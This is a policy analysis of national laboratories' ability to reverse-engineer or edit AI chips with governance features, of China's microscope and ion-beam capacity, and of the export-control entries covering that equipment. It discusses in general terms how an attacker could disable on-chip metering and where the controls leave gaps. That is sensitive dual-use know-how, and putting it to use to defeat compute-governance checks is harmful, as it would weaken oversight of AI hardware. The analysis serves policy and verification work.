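The United States is the most open about such programmes. The Department of Defense's *Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC)* describes a group of military organisations, including the NSA, that check hardware and software for weaknesses. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* says the agency detects and analyses vulnerabilities in chips for defence programmes. The guidance also sets three levels of assurance, according to how much a compromised chip would matter. Rambus, a company that sells security designs for chips, reports that the NSA published the first of three new guides to these levels in August 2026, along with a catalogue of threats to custom chips.

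Funding has grown since TRUST. Department of Defense budget papers show $19.2 million in 2017 for methods and standards for verifying chips, and $47.8 million for new approaches to trust. The navy's laboratory at Crane ran the overall strategy from day to day, according to another of the department's budget papers.

| Country | Laboratory or agency | Relevant work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Naval Surface Warfare Center, Crane | Laser microscopy of suspect chips | Official pages and a press release |
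| United States | NSA | Finding weaknesses in military chips | Official page |
| United States | Air Force Research Laboratory, with Battelle | Using failure-analysis tools to check chips | Publication |
| United States | Sandia National Laboratories | X-ray imaging, and research on Apple's keys | Publication, and a leaked document for the keys |
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ | Funding university research on secure hardware | Official pages, with its own laboratory work an inference |
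| France | CEA-Leti, Grenoble | Licensed security evaluation and research on attacks | Official pages and publications |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Certifying chips that private laboratories have attacked | Official pages, with its own capability an inference |
| Netherlands | Netherlands Forensic Institute | Recovering data from phones and memory chips | Official pages and publications |
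| China | CEPREI, Guangzhou | Failure analysis and reliability testing | Official pages and publications |
| China | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Evaluating the security of chips and other products | Official pages, with invasive attacks an inference |
| Russia | Elektronstandart, St Petersburg | Testing electronic components | Official pages, with invasive attacks an inference |
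| Russia | Federal Service for Technical and Export Control | Certifying security products through licensed laboratories | Official pages, with invasive attacks an inference |

Private evaluators do most of the laboratory work in Europe. France is a partial exception because CEA-Leti, a public research institute, has its own licensed evaluation laboratory. In 2017 its researchers used a very narrow X-ray beam at the European synchrotron in Grenoble to change the behaviour of single transistors in a microcontroller. The microcontroller's transistors were far larger than an AI chip's, but the experiment showed that X-rays can alter a circuit as well as image it. The Dutch forensic institute works for the police and the courts. Its staff seldom need to keep a phone working, but they have to get the data from the one phone they are given.

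CEPREI belongs to China's industry ministry, and its engineers publish regularly on how electronic components fail, so its skill in failure analysis is well documented. The evaluation centre checks products that Chinese government bodies and companies use, and Western researchers have linked it to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A body that certifies chips has to know how to attack them, and one with ties to an intelligence service could pass on what it learns. That is an inference, and public evidence that either institute has opened a protected foreign chip is lacking.

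Even less is publicly known about Russia. Elektronstandart tests components for Russian manufacturers, which requires some ability to open and examine them. It is unclear whether it can work on recent process nodes, and Russia makes no chips near the leading edge on which its engineers could practise.

*Tamper Resistance* notes that the best-equipped class of attacker now includes commercial competitors and university teams as well as national laboratories. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a state laboratory can do at least what university teams have published, especially if it can also hire from industry.

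### Defence, attack and treaty verification

Ordinary testing shows whether a chip does what its designer wanted, but it is much worse at showing whether the chip does anything else. Kimura, Waite and colleagues (2021) explain in *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* that designers normally cannot watch their chips being made, so they have to trust what the factory sends back. Engineers who check chips for the US Air Force therefore adopted the tools of failure analysis.

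The approach works fairly well on older nodes. In 2023, researchers at the Ruhr University and a Max Planck institute in Bochum compared SEM images of four chips with design files in which they had planted 40 changes. They found 37, and the three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip, the newest of the four.

How likely a factory is to tamper with chips is disputed. Knechtel (2021), in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology*, considers it rather unlikely, because discovery would ruin the factory's business, and thinks interference is more likely during distribution. Counterfeits are a more common worry. The American military buys only about 1 per cent of the world's chips, according to RoboticsTomorrow, so it has little influence over suppliers and has to check the chips it receives.

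An attacker would use the same equipment but would usually have no design file to compare the chip with. IRIS was meant to help analysts who lack that file, so an instrument it funded would be as useful for finding a licence check as for finding sabotage.

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem if two countries use a measuring device to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead. The host fears that the device will leak the warhead's design, the visitor fears that the host has rigged it, and neither can easily check a modern processor. Researchers at Princeton University suggested building such a device around a processor from the 1970s, which has only a few thousand transistors and was made before anyone had a reason to tamper with it for this purpose.

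If an agreement on AI relied on governed chips, inspectors could not tell from the outside whether a chip's meter still worked. They might choose chips at random from a data centre and have a laboratory compare them with a reference copy. A cut that disabled the meter should show up under a scanning electron microscope if the laboratory knew roughly where to look. If 1 per cent of the stock had been altered, a sample of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip.

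The country that receives the chips has its own reason to look inside them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a way to track them or switch them off remotely, and Nvidia denied that they did. A governed chip would contain such a feature by design, and China would want to confirm that it did only what the agreement said. To check this, its laboratories would need many of the same instruments and skills as they would to defeat the feature.

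## China's access to tools and its own manufacturers

Chinese laboratories bought most of their best failure-analysis instruments abroad, and they would keep those instruments even if foreign governments stopped new sales. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on which instruments China already has and how soon Chinese companies can make the rest.

### Imports

China imported $762 million of non-optical microscopes and their parts in 2022, more than any other country, according to OEC. Transmission electron microscopes made up much of that total. China imported 300 of them that year for 3 billion yuan ($416 million), according to The Korea Times' *China enters hi-tech imaging race with new 'core' electron microscope*.

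That leaves about $350 million for SEMs, dual-beam systems, equipment for studying crystals, and parts. If China had spent all of it on dual-beam systems at $1 million each, it would have bought about 350, so the true number was probably much lower. But even 50 a year would add up to 500 in a decade. The estimate is rough because it combines trade data with a newspaper's figure, and the customs category does not separate ion-beam systems from other microscopes.

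TradeInt's *China Import Data for Electron Microscopes Under HS Code 9012* puts Chinese imports in the same category at $2.05 billion in 2025, 2.7 times the 2022 total. TradeInt, which sells trade data, lists an Indonesian and a Turkish company in its records of these imports, so its total may include other countries' trade. A large increase is still plausible, since Czech sales to China alone nearly doubled in 2023.

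Chinese organisations bought 534 SEMs through public tenders in 2025 for 1.8 billion yuan, according to Guanyan's *Trends and Prospects of China's Scanning Electron Microscope Industry* (2026), a market-research outline. That is about $480,000 each, at 7 yuan to the dollar. Universities are the largest buyers through public tenders. Chip companies that buy without one would add to the total.

A few hundred installed dual-beam systems are far more than a class-wide attack needs, and they would also make some per-chip attacks feasible. With a hundred instruments, a one-hour edit on each of 10,000 chips would take two and a half working weeks, if China could find enough operators with the skill to make the edit.

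### University instruments

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's shared facility has a Zeiss Auriga, a dual-beam system with a gallium ion beam. The university's page *Dual-beam focused ion beam system(FIB)* lists chip circuit repair, failure analysis and cutting slices for transmission electron microscopes among the instrument's uses. Zeiss has newer models, but the Auriga is more modern than the FEI Strata 235 that IOActive used to read the RP2350's memory.

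The Auriga's ion beam has an image resolution of 2.5 nm, which matches the best figure for Thermo Fisher's circuit editors, but the Auriga lacks their precise navigation. Size could also be a problem, because the university prefers samples no larger than 2 by 2 centimetres and an H100 has twice that area even without its package. The instrument can hold samples up to 15 centimetres across, so staff could probably waive this preference.

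Chinese universities also buy such instruments for work unrelated to chips. Fujian University of Technology's *Technical Parameters for a Dual-Beam FIB System* specifies the same 2.5 nm resolution for a machine to be used on ceramics, stainless steel and aluminium alloys. Counting only chip laboratories would therefore understate how many machines China could use in an emergency, although operators used to cutting steel would need a lot of practice before working on an AI accelerator.

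### Failure analysis for hire

Service companies are a better guide to what Chinese engineers can do on chips. Wintech Nano, based in Suzhou, listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in March 2025 and has served about 2,000 customers. *Feasibility Report on the Use of Funds from the 2026 Share Issue* (2026) lists four generations of the company's services, in order: circuit edit, SEM imaging, transmission electron microscopy and nanoprobing. A fifth is in development. Wintech does not give the smallest node on which it has made an edit.

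The company wanted to raise up to 1.2 billion yuan from investors for four projects.

| Project | Equipment and installation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou headquarters | 412 million yuan | 473 million yuan |
| New laboratory in Qingdao | 288 million yuan | 505 million yuan |
| Singapore laboratory | 120 million yuan | 172 million yuan |
| AI model for chip analysis | 39 million yuan | 82 million yuan |

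Wintech's equipment for Suzhou and Qingdao would cost about $100 million, enough for 100 instruments at $1 million each. The company plans to concentrate on its two newest generations of service in Suzhou. Its net profit in 2025 was 62 million yuan, so it can hardly pay for the equipment from its own earnings.

In *Plan for the 2026 Share Issue* (2026), Wintech warns investors that Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea have a clear advantage in the technology and equipment for this work, and that trade disputes could raise Wintech's costs. It also describes a severe shortage of trained analysts. Wintech has a reason to list every risk it can think of, since companies may face complaints about risks they omit, but the shortage fits the evidence that the supply of skilled people limits this work at least as much as the supply of machines. The planned AI model is partly a response,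 since Wintech says that its industry relies heavily on experts' experience and that staff still identify defects by hand.

Wintech cites forecasts that Chinese companies would spend 12.6 billion yuan on outsourced chip analysis in 2025 and 18.2 billion in 2027. By its figures, China made up about a third of the world market in 2024, which implies that many other laboratories also do this work.

Wintech's founder set up the Singapore laboratory in 2004, opened the Suzhou one in 2012, and brought the Singapore business into the Suzhou company in 2017. The group's customers include Qualcomm, Broadcom and Applied Materials, so American companies already use a Chinese-owned laboratory. In August 2026 the company removed the Singapore expansion from its share issue because approval for overseas investment could cause delays, according to *Notice on Revisions to the 2026 Share Issue Plan* (2026).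 It still intends to pay for the expansion with other money.

An instrument shipped to Singapore could therefore be used for a Chinese parent company's work without entering China, and engineers could move between the two laboratories. This is ordinary business for Wintech, but a government that wanted to use export controls to deny China the tools would have to consider who owns a laboratory as well as where it is.

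### Chinese manufacturers

The Chinese instrument closest to what an attacker would need is the DB550, a dual-beam system made by CIQTEK in Hefei. CIQTEK says it developed the ion column entirely in-house and used the DB550 to prepare a sample from a 5 nm chip for a transmission electron microscope. The images reportedly showed intact transistor fins, clear layers, and no detectable disorder in the silicon.

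That would be a good result for an ion beam, but CIQTEK describes only one sample and gives neither its thickness nor a success rate. A slice 100 nm thick is much easier to cut than one of 20 to 30 nm, and a laboratory that analyses thousands of failures a year cares more about consistency than about its best slice. Thermo Fisher does publish success rates for its competing machine, though on chips that it selected.

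The test also used a non-working sample. Editing a working chip takes much more than a good ion column, and CIQTEK makes no claim about circuit edit in its account of the test.

No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of CIQTEK's DB550 on a recent chip. Dealers in Britain and the United States sell CIQTEK instruments, so foreign engineers should be able to arrange such a test. Comparing the DB550 with a Zeiss or Thermo Fisher system on the same chip would be much more informative than the manufacturer's pictures.

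CIQTEK is growing quickly from a small base. GMT8 Press reports revenue of 151 million yuan in 2022, 400 million in 2023 and 501 million in 2024, with a net loss each year. The company also sells other scientific instruments, including spectrometers. Even if all its 2024 revenue, about $70 million, had come from microscopes, it would have been less than a tenth of what China spent on imports in this category in 2022. Wintech's planned equipment purchases for Suzhou and Qingdao exceed CIQTEK's 2024 sales.

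Investors expect much more from CIQTEK, which offered 10 per cent of its shares in Shanghai in 2026 at 21.22 yuan each, according to *Notice on the Prospectus for an Initial Public Offering*. That would raise about 849 million yuan and value the company at about $1.2 billion, well above the $711 million that Shimadzu paid for Tescan. The price is weak evidence of how good CIQTEK's microscopes are, but it means the company can probably afford several more years of losses while it develops them.

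Chinese makers have made the most visible progress in transmission electron microscopes. Bioland Laboratory, a research institute in Guangzhou, announced the first Chinese model, the 120 kV TH-F120, in January 2024. CIQTEK introduced a 200 kV model in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Domestic 200 kV Transmission Electron Microscope Reaches Volume Delivery*, gives its finest resolution as 0.1 nm. Higher voltage helps electrons pass through dense materials, such as the metal wiring in chips.

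| Instrument | Maker | Type | Maker's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB550 | CIQTEK | Dual-beam system | Prepared a sample from a 5 nm chip |
| TEM-F200 | CIQTEK | 200 kV transmission electron microscope | 0.1 nm resolution, ready for volume delivery |
| TH-F120 | Bioland | 120 kV transmission electron microscope | Ready for mass production |
| TH-F120C | Bioland | 120 kV transmission electron microscope for frozen samples | 0.23 nm resolution, all critical components developed in-house |

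Announcements in state media deserve some scepticism. In January 2024 Science and Technology Daily reported that China could end its complete dependence on imported transmission electron microscopes. Nearly three years later, Wu wrote in the same newspaper that Chinese users still depended seriously on foreign companies for instruments, key parts, repairs and software. Global Times' *China unveils homegrown 120kV cryo-electron microscope built on HarmonyOS, breaking foreign monopoly* (2026) presents Bioland's latest model as a breakthrough, but the microscope is mainly for studying biological molecules and viruses.

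These microscopes matter less to governed chips than the publicity suggests, because an attacker who wants to read a key or cut a wire can mostly do so with an SEM and a FIB. China has also been making SEMs for much longer. KYKY, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has sold them for decades.

### Choke points, tax breaks and procurement

In 2018, after the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, Science and Technology Daily published a list of 35 "choke point" technologies for which China depended on foreigners. The newspaper is affiliated with the Ministry of Science and Technology, so people often treat the list as official, but it was journalism and had no legal force. It included transmission and scanning electron microscopes but not focused ion beams, nanoprobers or laser probers.

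Chinese policy now pushes buyers towards domestic instruments while letting them import what they still need. Under the Ministry of Finance's *Notice on Import Tax Preferences to Support Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2026), research institutes, universities and national laboratories can import scientific equipment free of customs duty and value-added tax if China cannot make it or the Chinese version is not good enough. The exemption covers the five-year plan that began in 2026, so policymakers evidently expect laboratories to keep buying foreign equipment for some time.

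The exemption also gives Chinese manufacturers a commercial reason to make bold claims. If officials accept that a Chinese dual-beam system is as good as a German one, a university loses its tax break on the German one and has to pay more for it. CIQTEK therefore gains from convincing people that the DB550 works on 5 nm chips, whether or not many customers need it to.

Government procurement adds a second incentive. Since January 2026, officials comparing bids have treated the price of a domestic product as 20 per cent lower than it is. A supplier can claim the preference by declaring that its product meets the domestic standard. Shanghai Jicai Huizhi's *Declaration of Conformity with the Domestic Product Standard*, for example, states that Chinese-made components account for at least 80 per cent of the cost of its equipment for teaching students to make simple chips. The equipment includes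 a basic probing station from a company in Henan province.

The rule should help Chinese SEM makers most, because universities are the largest buyers. It may also persuade foreign companies to move work to China, since the test depends on where a product and its parts come from. A company that assembled dual-beam systems there from mostly Chinese parts could compete for these contracts on better terms, and China would gain suppliers and trained staff.

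The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The University of Science and Technology of China, where CIQTEK's founders came from, has been on it since May 2024. Listing a microscope maker would make it harder for the company to buy American parts, such as detectors or electronics, but would not stop it from selling microscopes in the United States, because the list does not restrict imports from listed companies.

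How much an entry would hurt depends on who makes the parts inside the machine. CIQTEK says it controls the development of every critical component, which could mean that it makes them all or that it designs some and buys them from others. It does not say who makes the needle that emits the electrons or the gallium source for the ion beam.

### What China still imports

Chinese manufacturers' clearest gaps are in the more specialised tools. None appears to sell a laser prober, an electron-beam prober or a dedicated nanoprober for recent nodes. Wintech, which sells nanoprobing as a service, therefore almost certainly uses foreign instruments, most likely from Thermo Fisher or Hitachi. The probing station in the Shanghai teaching laboratory cannot replace a nanoprober, because its optical microscope cannot show contacts 50 nm apart.

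Circuit editors are in a similar position, though a Chinese laboratory could use a good dual-beam system instead for the wider wires. High-end electron and ion columns are harder to judge, because CIQTEK now claims to make its own and the buyers who would know how good they are have not published their results. Chinese makers sell nothing comparable to a helium or neon beam.

Fujian University of Technology asks for an ion source that lasts at least 1,000 hours, so a busy machine would need a couple a year. Gallium sources should not be a serious obstacle for China, which produces nearly all of the world's newly mined gallium. Xenon plasma sources are more complicated, and a shortage of them would make it slower to strip large areas. A foreign supplier can still cause trouble by withholding the source that fits its own column, even if another company makes a good source.

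For now, foreign companies compete openly for Chinese customers. Thermo Fisher Scientific, for example, advertises its dual-beam systems in Chinese and offers its usual range, including automated sample preparation and local applications support.

### What China could do to a 5 nm chip without further imports

China's own chip factories are the strongest evidence of its abilities. SMIC, the country's leading manufacturer, has made 7 nm chips for Huawei's phones since 2023. It could not have raised its yield without engineers who can strip, probe and image transistors at that node. The same instruments mostly work on 5 nm chips, which are one generation further on. Some of those engineers could advise or join a state laboratory, which has its own staff and instruments.

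The judgements below assume that the imported instruments keep running and that the attacker has the H100 or a similar chip but not its design files.

| Task on a 5 nm chip | Could China do it now? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strip and photograph a small area | Yes | Many SEMs and dual-beam systems, including Chinese ones |
| Photograph the whole chip and reconstruct its circuits | Probably, over months or years | Enough microscopes, but difficult stripping and a lot of analysis |
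| Cut slices for a transmission electron microscope | Yes | Routine on imported machines, and CIQTEK claims to do it too |
| Measure single transistors | Yes, in some laboratories | Nanoprobing is on sale from Wintech |
| Read signals from a running chip with a laser | Perhaps | Foreign probers, and no published success without a layout |
| Edit a wide wire in the upper layers | Probably | Experience in circuit edit and many gallium beams |
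| Edit the thinnest wires | Doubtful | Gallium cuts are too wide, for Chinese and foreign laboratories alike |

The limit in the last row comes more from physics than from access to tools. China may have no helium, neon or caesium machine that can do what the published gallium cuts cannot, but there is little evidence that American or European laboratories can reliably do it either. Restricting today's tools would therefore remove few of the abilities in the table. It would mostly limit how many laboratories have those abilities and how long their machines keep working.

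Chinese companies are catching up much faster on some tools than on others. If imports stopped, they could probably supply most laboratories with ordinary SEMs within a few years, with some loss of quality. They are further behind on dual-beam systems, and the DB550 is the main evidence that the gap is narrowing. A 200 kV transmission electron microscope that CIQTEK says it can deliver in volume came about eight years after the choke-point list. Nobody outside the companies knows how close a Chinese nanoprober or laser prober is.

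Newer chips could widen the gap again, because backside power will make laboratories depend on Thermo Fisher's electron-beam prober, which China could not easily replace. Few Chinese laboratories are likely to have one yet, so a restriction now would take effect before most purchases. But on-chip metering may be as much as eight years from wide use, which would give a Chinese competitor about as long to develop a rival prober as CIQTEK and Bioland needed to go from nothing to a 200 kV microscope.

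## How export controls classify the equipment

A company that wants to ship an ion beam system or a laser prober from the United States to China first has to find the instrument's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which determines which US export rules apply. The code depends on what the maker designed the instrument for and how well it performs. Two instruments that would be equally useful against a governed chip can therefore fall under very different rules.

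### How to read a code

The codes come from the American export rules, in eCFR's online *The Commerce Control List*, current to 12 August 2026. The first digit is the category, and 3 means electronics. The letter gives the type of item, with B for test, inspection and production equipment, D for software, and E for technology, meaning know-how such as designs and manuals. So 3B903 covers a type of electronics equipment, and 3D907 covers a type of software.

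The last three digits of a classification number show roughly where the control came from. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses 900 to 979 for items that the United States and partner countries restrict outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and 990 to 999 for items that the United States restricts alone. American goods that fit no entry on the control list are labelled EAR99 and rarely need a licence.

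Each entry also lists its reasons for control, which determine where exports need a licence. The national-security and regional-stability controls on 3B903 apply worldwide. Anti-terrorism controls apply to only a few countries, such as North Korea, and not to China.

An exporter usually works out the code itself, but it can ask the Bureau for a ruling. Makers of failure-analysis tools do not appear to publish their codes, so an outsider has to classify an instrument from the wording of the list, and the maker may reasonably disagree.

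### The microscope entry

Entry 3B903 covers SEM equipment designed for imaging semiconductor devices or integrated circuits. The Bureau created it in September 2024 to hinder reverse engineering. An instrument belongs in 3B903 only if it meets all seven of the entry's limits.

| Limit in 3B903 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Stage placement accuracy better than 30 nm | The stage puts the sample within 30 nm of the requested spot |
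| Stage position measured by laser interferometry | The instrument tracks the stage with laser light as a ruler |
| Position calibration within a field of view, based on laser interferometer measurement | The same kind of ruler corrects distortion inside each picture |
| Collection and storage of images with more than 200 million pixels | Each picture is at least about 14,000 pixels square |
| Overlap of fields of view below 5 per cent, vertically and horizontally | The microscope images little of the chip twice |
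| Stitching overlap below 50 nm | Neighbouring pictures join almost exactly |
| Accelerating voltage above 21 kV | The electrons hit the sample fast enough to go well below the surface |

Together these describe a machine that photographs a chip as a grid of pictures and joins them precisely. With pixels 5 nm apart, a 200-million-pixel picture covers a square about 71 micrometres wide, so one fine layer of an H100 needs about 163,000 pictures. The list does not explain the 50 nm limit, but it presumably refers to the error in joining two pictures rather than the width of their overlap, since a 5 per cent overlap would be more than 3 micrometres wide.

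This precision is low for recent chips. The thinnest wires on a 5 nm chip repeat every 30 nm, so an error of 50 nm could join a wire to the wrong neighbour. An analyst whose microscope barely met the control threshold would still need software to correct the joins.

An instrument must meet every limit to fall under the entry. A maker could therefore avoid it by selling an otherwise identical microscope with a top voltage of 20 kV, which would still image exposed wiring well because slower electrons stay nearer the surface. Doing without the laser-measured stage would be harder.

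An ordinary laboratory SEM usually lacks a stage that precise. Many reach 30 kV, and some can store pictures of the required size, but their motors typically place a sample only to within a micrometre or so. The user can compensate by overlapping neighbouring pictures more, so that software can match their shared features. If one fine layer of an H100 takes 38 days to image without overlap, it would take about 42 days with a 5 per cent overlap and 53 with 15 per cent. A precise stage helps most over blocks of memory, where neighbouring pictures look so alike that software can easily misalign them.

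One of the two notes to 3B903 confirms that the entry includes SEMs designed for recovering chip designs. The other excludes SEMs that accept a standard wafer carrier, the sealed box in which factories move wafers between machines. A wafer-scale imaging SEM therefore belongs in 3B903 if it meets all seven limits and a technician loads it by hand. If it takes wafers from a factory carrier, it may belong in 3B993, an entry for chipmaking equipment. That entry includes inspection machines for 300 mm wafers that can detect defects of 21 nm or smaller and have at least one further feature, such as an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nm or better.

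Machines that draw patterns with an electron beam also tend to have laser-measured stages, because they build up a pattern from many small fields. Researchers at the University of Queensland converted one into a measuring SEM. It is doubtful whether a converted machine counts as "designed for" imaging chips. A new pattern writer for making chips falls under another entry, 3B001.f.4, if its beam is 15 nm wide or narrower. But a laboratory in China could convert a machine it already owns without importing anything.

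### The software entry

Entry 3D907 covers software that extracts layout data from SEM images, aligns one layer with another, and generates either a multi-layer layout or a netlist. The layout data is in GDSII, a standard file format for chip layouts, or an equivalent such as OASIS.

The definition joins these functions with "and", so a program that only stitches pictures or only recognises wires seems to fall outside it, and a laboratory could do the whole job with several separate programs. The definition also mentions only SEM images, which leaves out software for the X-ray images that the Paul Scherrer Institute makes. American export rules generally don't apply to software published for anyone to download, so they probably don't restrict most of the research tools that Karadağ and colleagues tested.

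A related entry, 3D901, covers software for making these microscopes, and another, 3E901, covers the know-how. When the Bureau explained the rule, it said 3D901 also covers software for operating and maintaining them. But the entry's text covers only software for development and production, and exporters have to follow that text.

### Ion beams and probers

The 2024 rule added no controls on tools that cut chips or measure single transistors. Its one new entry for probing, 3B904, covers equipment that tests wafers for quantum devices at 4.5 kelvin or colder. Most failure-analysis tools remain under 3B992, a much less restrictive general entry for inspection and test equipment.

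| Instrument | Likely entry | Reasons for control |
|---|---|---|
| SEM that meets all seven limits | 3B903 | National security, regional stability, anti-terrorism |
| SEM for inspecting wafers in a factory | 3B993.q | Regional stability, anti-terrorism |
| Ordinary laboratory SEM | Probably EAR99 | None |
| Circuit editor | 3B992.b.6 | Anti-terrorism |
| Dual-beam system for chip analysis | 3B992.b.6 | Anti-terrorism |
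| Dual-beam system for general research | 3B992.b.6 or EAR99 | Anti-terrorism or none |
| Nanoprober | 3B992.b.3 or EAR99 | Anti-terrorism or none |
| Laser prober | 3B992.b.5 | Anti-terrorism |
| Electron-beam prober | 3B992.b.5 if designed for 3 keV or below | Anti-terrorism |
| Ion-beam or electron-beam mask writer | 3B001.f.3 | National security, anti-terrorism |

Paragraph b.6 closely matches a circuit editor. It covers computer-controlled, multifunctional FIB systems specially designed for making, repairing, testing or analysing the layout of masks or semiconductor devices. The system must also control its beam position to within 1 micrometre or convert digital signals to analogue ones with more than 12 bits of accuracy. Any current editor easily meets the positioning requirement, since it has to hit wires tens of nanometres wide.

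The entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, so it does not by itself require a licence for China. The United States therefore places tighter controls on a microscope that helps an attacker read a governed chip than on the ion beam that could change one. The 1-micrometre limit would be a poor basis for a stricter rule, because nearly every FIB on the market meets it. To restrict circuit editors alone, the Bureau would need a new definition, perhaps based on how accurately the machine finds a buried wire.

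A stricter entry, 3B001.f.3, covers ion-beam equipment, but only if it is specially designed for making masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. A mask writer qualifies if its beam is narrower than 65 nm and it places images with an error below 17 nm, or if it aligns a second layer to within 23 nm. A gallium editor's spot is 5 to 10 nm wide, well below the 65 nm limit, but the entry does not cover the editor because its maker designed it for another purpose. Paragraph f.4, on writing patterns directly, covers only electron beams.

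Two tests apply to a dual-beam system, one for its SEM and one for its ion beam. The SEM usually falls outside 3B903 because it lacks the laser-measured stage. The ion beam belongs in b.6 if the maker specially designed the system for chips, which is probably true of models for chip factories but doubtful for a general-purpose model that a university buys to study steel. *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) has a general note on controlled components inside uncontrolled goods, so a maker could not safely avoid the controls on a restricted microscope just by attaching an ion beam to it.

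Nanoprobers are the hardest tools to classify. Paragraph b.3 covers computer-controlled wafer probing equipment that can position its probes more finely than 3.5 micrometres, and every nanoprober is far more precise than that. But many nanoprobers take a single chip or a fragment instead of a wafer. An exporter could argue that such a model is not wafer probing equipment, which would probably make it EAR99.

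Laser probers are easier to classify. Paragraph b.5 covers laser systems that probe a running chip without touching it, provided they have a feature such as fixtures for electrical tests. It also covers electron-beam systems designed to work at 3 keV or below. Even if the Meridian EX fits that description, it is subject only to an anti-terrorism control, although it is among the tools China would find hardest to replace.

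The other general entry, 3B991, adds little. It covers lasers that repair or trim finished circuits, as well as equipment for removing defects from masks, and is again controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Both 3B991 and 3B992 exclude general-purpose SEMs in several places, which is the main reason to expect an ordinary SEM to be EAR99.

### Licences, exceptions and foreign staff

Exporters need a licence to send a 3B903 microscope to any country unless an exception applies. The Bureau presumes approval of applications for countries in its group A:1, mostly Wassenaar members, and denial for those in groups D:1 and D:5. China is in both D:1, which covers countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo.

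The Bureau decides case by case for all other destinations. It considers whether the export could add to the military potential of a country in the D groups or destabilise the region. Singapore is in this category, so if Wintech Nano's laboratory there ordered a 3B903 microscope from the United States, the Bureau would review the order. The laboratory could probably buy an American circuit editor without a licence, unless the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

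The Bureau made the exceptions narrower than usual. Exporters cannot use the exception for low-value shipments or the one that normally eases trade with close allies. The main remaining exception is for countries with equivalent controls. A few others apply in limited form, including one for replacement parts.

Companies need permission to share know-how about these microscopes with foreign staff only if the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a D:1 or D:5 country. An engineer born in China who has since become a Canadian citizen is therefore exempt. Anyone who already had access to the know-how and worked for the company on 6 September 2024 is also exempt, including for later versions of the technology.

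The Bureau was stricter about gate-all-around transistors than about microscopes. Companies can keep sharing gate-all-around technology with existing staff from the D groups only under a general licence that requires annual reports. The Bureau imposed no such reporting for microscopes.

These rules cover the know-how for developing and producing the microscopes, so a Chinese researcher can operate one at an American university without a licence for that know-how. They do little to stop people from learning to image chips, the skill an attacker would need.

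The Bureau issued the rule as an interim one and invited comments until 5 November 2024, including on the clarity and scope of the new entries. Its detailed questions were about hiring in quantum computing and did not mention microscopes. In August 2026 the American entry still had the seven limits that Britain had adopted earlier in 2024, so the comments do not seem to have changed them.

### End-use rules for Chinese factories

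An instrument whose export classification code doesn't require a licence may still need one because of who is buying it. BIS's rule *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes the restrictions the United States imposed in October 2022 on support for developing and producing advanced chips in China. BIS later extended these controls to Macau because goods sent there might go on to mainland China.

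These end-use rules can apply to any item under American jurisdiction, even one labelled EAR99, if the exporter knows that it will go to a factory making advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" means processes of about 16 nm or below. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines "production" broadly, to include inspection, testing and quality assurance, and the American definition is similar. A circuit editor or laser prober for an advanced SMIC factory would therefore need a licence even though its classification code alone would not require one. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, which is a separate reason to need a licence.

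Export controls are harder to apply to a separate service laboratory such as Wintech Nano, which makes no chips but may have customers that do. An American supplier would have to judge whether an instrument sent to Suzhou would support production in an advanced factory, and the answer could change with each job the laboratory took on.

Two further rules depend on who receives the item. One is the Entity List, and the other requires a licence for many goods controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, including those in 3B992, if the exporter knows that the user is the Chinese military. Both rules work best when the exporter knows the real user. It would be difficult to catch a university that bought a dual-beam system for materials research and later lent it to a state laboratory.

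The Bureau widened the controls on chipmaking equipment in December 2024. The US government justified the new rule by citing China's aim of an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry that does not rely on foreign suppliers. Entry 3B993 refers exporters to the end-use and Entity List provisions. The entry does not name ion-beam instruments for failure analysis, which were still in 3B992 as of August 2026.

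### Matching entries in Britain, Europe and Japan

Spain, France and Britain restricted these microscopes before the United States did. In March 2024 Britain announced three new national entries, PL9013 to PL9015, according to *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls*, a note by the British trade consultancy Strong & Herd. PL9013 had the same seven limits and two notes as 3B903. It covered software for extracting chip layouts in almost the same words as 3D907, and also restricted powerful AI chips. The match suggests that the partner countries had agreed on the wording before the United States published its rule.

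*License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists the countries whose controls BIS accepts as equivalent. By 2 December 2024, 14 countries besides the United States qualified for both the microscope and the layout software.

| Date accepted for 3B903 | Countries |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2024 | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain |
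| 17 September 2024 | Denmark, Finland, Japan |
| 1 November 2024 | Norway |
| 2 December 2024 | Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovenia |

A country qualifies only if its controls have equivalent technical parameters, so the Japanese and Dutch entries should be close to the American one. Japan and the Netherlands still make their own licensing decisions for China.

Only 8 of the European Union's 27 members were in the table. Latvia was missing, and so was Czechia, which exported more microscopes and parts than any other country in 2022. A Czech company could therefore have sold China a microscope that a German company needed a licence to export, unless Czechia had restricted it separately.

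The EU closed this gap on 15 November 2025, when an update adding SEM equipment to its common list took effect, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The list applies directly in every member state, so the control now applies in Brno as well as Oberkochen. Allen and Goldston had described national measures as the way for members to restrict semiconductor equipment without agreement in Wassenaar, but the common list is now another way to do so.

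AFM, a Spanish manufacturers' association, gives the new codes as 3B503 for the microscopes and 3D507 for the layout software. Both are the American codes with a 5 in place of the 9. National authorities still decide each application, so Czechia could approve sales that the United States would refuse.

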